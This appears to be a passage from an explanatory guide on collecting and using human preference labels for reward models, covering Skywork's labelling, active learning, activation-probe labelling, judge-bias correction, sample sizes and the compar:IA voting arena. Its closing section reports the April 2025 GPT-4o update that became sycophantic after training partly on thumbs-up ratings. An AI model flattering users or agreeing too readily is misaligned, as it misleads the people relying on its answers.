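5. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar pairs with human labels.

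The second stage used no human annotators. It relied on the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs. One of its filters kept a pair if the existing label agreed with the reward model trained on human-checked pairs and with either the other reward model or the language models. People who examined a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed.

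People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, which is under 2% of the 26 million. The true number may be much lower, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these would cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

### What the human labels added

On an early version of the collection, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels to the small starting set brought no improvement. But about 290,000 sorted pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

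The researchers also tested parts of the first round separately. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the score from filtering with language models alone. After all eight rounds, the full first stage reached 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version that filtered and corrected pairs without human guidance.

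But the human judgement was only partly responsible for this result. In another test, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help.

| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
| --- | --- |
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the models' notes | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, language models and full instructions | 74.2 |

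The three sets initially differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels could be chance. For a new domain, this suggests that 500 labels from specialists with time to look things up may be more useful than several thousand quick opinions.

Some subjects may need fewer human labels than these results imply. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on mathematical web pages to score the real continuation of a passage above continuations of other passages. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, and by up to 16.1 on its maths questions. These gains are measured from an untrained reward model, which makes large gains easier. Even so, the trained models were competitive with Skywork's models of similar size when they chose between solutions to maths problems.

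Skywork's human labels cover a narrow set of judgements. More than 95% of the pairs are in English. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. They also worked from guidelines drafted by language models, which the researchers acknowledge may miss minority preferences. For the son's quarrel with his father, members of the community would have to write or correct the guideline.

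### Choosing which pairs to label

Skywork's search looks for pairs like those the reward model got wrong. Other methods, known as active learning, calculate which new label would teach the reward model most. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues give a formula for this under the Bradley-Terry model. For a reward model that uses only one feature of a response, such as its length, it reduces to

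information = p (1 − p) × (difference between the two responses in that feature)²

where p is the predicted probability that people prefer one particular response. The first part, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when the prediction is even, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A label on an evenly balanced pair therefore provides about 25 times as much information as one on a pair whose outcome seems almost certain, if the responses differ equally. Two nearly identical answers also give an even prediction, but their label teaches little because their features hardly differ.

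A reward model with thousands of features can have precise estimates for some and uncertain estimates for others. Some methods choose a whole batch of pairs at once so that they cover different features. Others choose the pair for which the estimated difference in reward between the two responses is least certain. If people are evenly divided on a pair, the prediction stays at 50%, but the estimate becomes more certain with each label, so these methods avoid wasting more labels on that pair.

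How much information a label gives also depends on the annotator. If the reward model includes a reliability number for each annotator, the information grows with the square of that number. On an evenly balanced pair, one label from an annotator with a reliability of 1.0 gives as much information as four from an annotator with 0.5. One method in the survey lets reliability vary by subject and chooses the pair and the annotator together. In a rare medical specialty, it could send difficult dosing questions to the specialist and questions about clarity to other doctors.

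All these calculations depend on the reward model's current predictions. If it gives a 99% probability that the six-year answer to the asbestos question is better, the pair looks uninformative and a solicitor may never see it. Skywork's search can find more cases like a confident mistake only after somebody has labelled the first one. A developer should therefore spend part of a steering budget on randomly chosen pairs, especially in a domain where nobody knows what the reward model gets wrong.

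### Spreading 500 labels through a model's activations

Once people have labelled a few hundred pairs, a developer can use them to label many more. *Constitutional AI* and RLAIF prompt a model to judge which response is better, but *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* uses the model's internal activations. The researchers ran both responses in each of 500 labelled pairs through a language model and recorded activations from its middle layers. They trained a simple probe on these activations to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, used it to label up to 50,000 other pairs, and then trained the model on those labels.

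The probe was right 58–62% of the time on HH-RLHF, 60–63% on UltraFeedback and 75–79% on Nectar, another general preference dataset. Small models did no better than chance on any of these when the researchers asked them which response was better. Larger models did much better on Nectar, where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 89.9%, but they were still no better than chance on HH-RLHF.

Even labels this noisy can help if there are enough of them. On HH-RLHF, the researchers compared DPO on the probe's labels with DPO on the original 500 human labels alone. A judge model favoured the probe version for four of five language models, although one of these margins was only 38.0% to 37.6%. The advantage disappeared when DPO without the probe used between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, so in this test the probe made 500 labels roughly as useful as two to five times as many.

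The paper makes a stronger claim for IPO, a variant of DPO, which often did as well with the probe's labels as with 50,000 original labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on the probe's labels lost to models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. The wins over the original labels are therefore probably due more to how IPO behaved in these experiments than to the quality of the probe's labels.

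For communities outside the mainstream, the more important result is that alignment reduced the separation between the activations of preferred and rejected responses on PRISM. On standard datasets, alignment increased this separation by up to 40%. The researchers conclude that aligned models are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those used in alignment.

The evidence is a plot of one small Llama model's activations, with no measurement of how far accuracy fell. But a developer can test the idea with little work by training separate probes on the pretrained and aligned versions of a model, then comparing how well they predict the community's labels.

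The researchers also tried the whole method on PRISM, using 500 labels from participants in Africa aged 18 to 24. In six of eight comparisons, the resulting model's answers were more similar to responses this group had preferred than were the answers of a model trained on all the group's labels. A program measured the similarity, and nobody from the group judged the new answers. The group also spans a continent, so its labels can't show what any particular community wants.

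### Correcting a judge model

A judge model can compare thousands of answers in a few hours, but it may favour one side too often. A larger panel of judges won't necessarily remove the bias, because models make many of the same mistakes. If people label some of the same pairs of answers, a developer can measure the bias and subtract it.

Suppose a law firm has two versions of an assistant, A and B, and wants to know how often clients would prefer A. A judge model compares their answers to 10,000 questions and chooses A in 80% of them. The firm then picks 200 of these questions at random and asks people to compare the same answers. On the 200, the judge chose A in 80% and people chose A in 68%. The corrected estimate is

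judge's rate on all pairs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the sample) = 80% + (68% − 80%) = 68%

This is the same as the people's rate on the 200, but the other 9,800 pairs help when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the 200 included more questions on which A did well, the judge might choose A in 84% of them and people in 72%. People's labels alone would give an estimate of 72%, but the corrected estimate is 80% + (72% − 84%) = 68%. Statisticians call a general form of this method prediction-powered inference.

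The precision depends on how often people and the judge disagree about individual pairs, which the overall rates don't show. With the 200 human labels alone, the 95% interval is 6.5 points either side of 68%. The table shows the effect of adding the judge's labels. In every row, the judge chose A in 160 of the 200 pairs and people chose A in 136.

| Judge chose A, people chose B | Judge chose B, people chose A | 95% interval around 68% |
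| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 pairs | 0 pairs | ± 4.6 points |
| 30 pairs | 6 pairs | ± 5.7 points |
| 42 pairs | 18 pairs | ± 7.4 points |

In the top row, 200 human labels combined with the judge's results give as precise an estimate as 400 human labels alone. In the bottom row, adding the judge's results makes the estimate less precise, so the firm should give those results less weight.

The 200 pairs must be a random sample. If the firm used pairs that active learning had chosen because they were difficult, the judge would probably make more mistakes on them than on the rest, and the correction would be too large. The sample also has to be big enough for each subject that matters. If only 20 of the 200 pairs concern time limits, the estimate from those 20 human labels has an interval of about 20 points either way.

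This method corrects an average but doesn't correct individual labels. In the middle row, people would reverse about 19% of the judge's choices of A and 15% of its choices of B, but the firm doesn't know which ones. The firm can still use those rates in training, for example by treating each choice of A as 81% likely to be right. A simpler technique, label smoothing, treats every label as equally uncertain.

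In the experiments with probes, a small DPO model lost 63% of comparisons to one trained on the original labels. Strong smoothing reduced this to 32.8%. About three-quarters of the avoided losses became ties rather than wins, so the smoothing mostly prevented harm.

### How many labels a check needs

For a reward model with measured accuracy a on n random pairs, the 95% interval extends on each side by about

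margin = 1.96 × √( a (1 − a) / n )

If measured accuracy is 70% on 100 pairs, the margin of error is 9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about 3 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

Comparing two reward models takes more. Suppose one is right 70% of the time and the other 75%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each set needs

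n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 pairs

or 2,500 in total. Testing both reward models on the same pairs is much cheaper, since only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong separate them. If the better model alone is right on 10% of pairs and the worse one alone on 5%, about 460 pairs are enough.

These figures assume that the labels are correct and the pairs are independent, but pairs from a single ranking are not independent. Labelling mistakes usually make the reward model seem less accurate than it is. If the model is right 80% of the time and the annotators are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model's measured accuracy will be about 74%, and labelling more pairs will not correct this.

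Choosing between many models on one small test set tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. If a developer tests 20 reward models that are all 70% accurate on 100 pairs, and their results vary independently, the best will score about 78% by luck. A fair estimate of the winner's accuracy requires labels that were not used to choose it.

Rare but serious errors need a separate check. If specialists read 300 random answers and find no unsafe dose, the true rate is probably below 1%, but an assistant that answers 100,000 questions could still recommend hundreds of unsafe doses. Specialists can find such errors faster by checking answers to questions where a wrong dose is likely, but the developer shouldn't report the error rate on those questions as the average for all questions.

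A project with 1,000 labels might therefore use 500 to steer the model and 500 to check it. At 70% accuracy, the check would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The 500 labels used for steering would be enough for the probe method, whose results improved little beyond that number.

### Votes from the French public

Projects that need more judgements than they can buy sometimes ask users for them. *compar:IA* describes an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for one. The website then names the models and estimates how much energy they used. Visitors can also react to individual messages. Without paying voters, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, about 89% of them in French.

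These votes come directly from people reading French, so they can record things that translated labels miss, such as an answer that is too familiar in tone. The team is adapting the site for other European languages, starting with Danish, and hopes to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. The French site needed more than 300,000 visitors to collect its 250,000 votes. A similar site for Bodo would have to attract a large share of the language's speakers to collect as many, but a few thousand votes would be enough for many of the checks above.

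It is much harder to say whose preferences the votes represent. Visitors don't need an account, and the site doesn't record their age, occupation or country. A vote in French could come from Lyon, Dakar or Montreal. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital skills programme expected that it would bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. The votes may therefore increasingly reflect what students like, and nobody can reweight the votes to match the population without information about the voters.

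Professional questions are also rare, with law and health each accounting for about 3% of the topics. This is partly because the site may publish any prompt, so a doctor is unlikely to enter a patient's details. The team is considering separate arenas for professions, with selected participants and restricted access. Voters may also favour long or confident answers, or vote without reading both. A developer could estimate how much this matters by having specialists relabel a random sample, as the law firm did to check its judge model.

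Removing conversations that seem to contain personal data reduces the total by about 5%. Some model providers also forbid the use of their answers for training. Developers could still generate new answers to the prompts, but the old votes wouldn't apply to those answers.

### What a thumbs-up measures

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had introduced users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional reward signal, alongside changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

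The ratings were therefore one suspected cause among several. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlights, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before the release. Its measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that had helped train the model. If users like flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off". But they hadn't been explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went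 ahead because the results from users were positive.

More ratings of the same kind would have made the trial's results more precise without revealing the problem. A thumbs-up records how one person felt on reading an answer, before finding out whether the advice worked. If the son asks who was right about the land and the model answers that he was, he may well click thumbs-up, but his father and aunt don't rate the answer.
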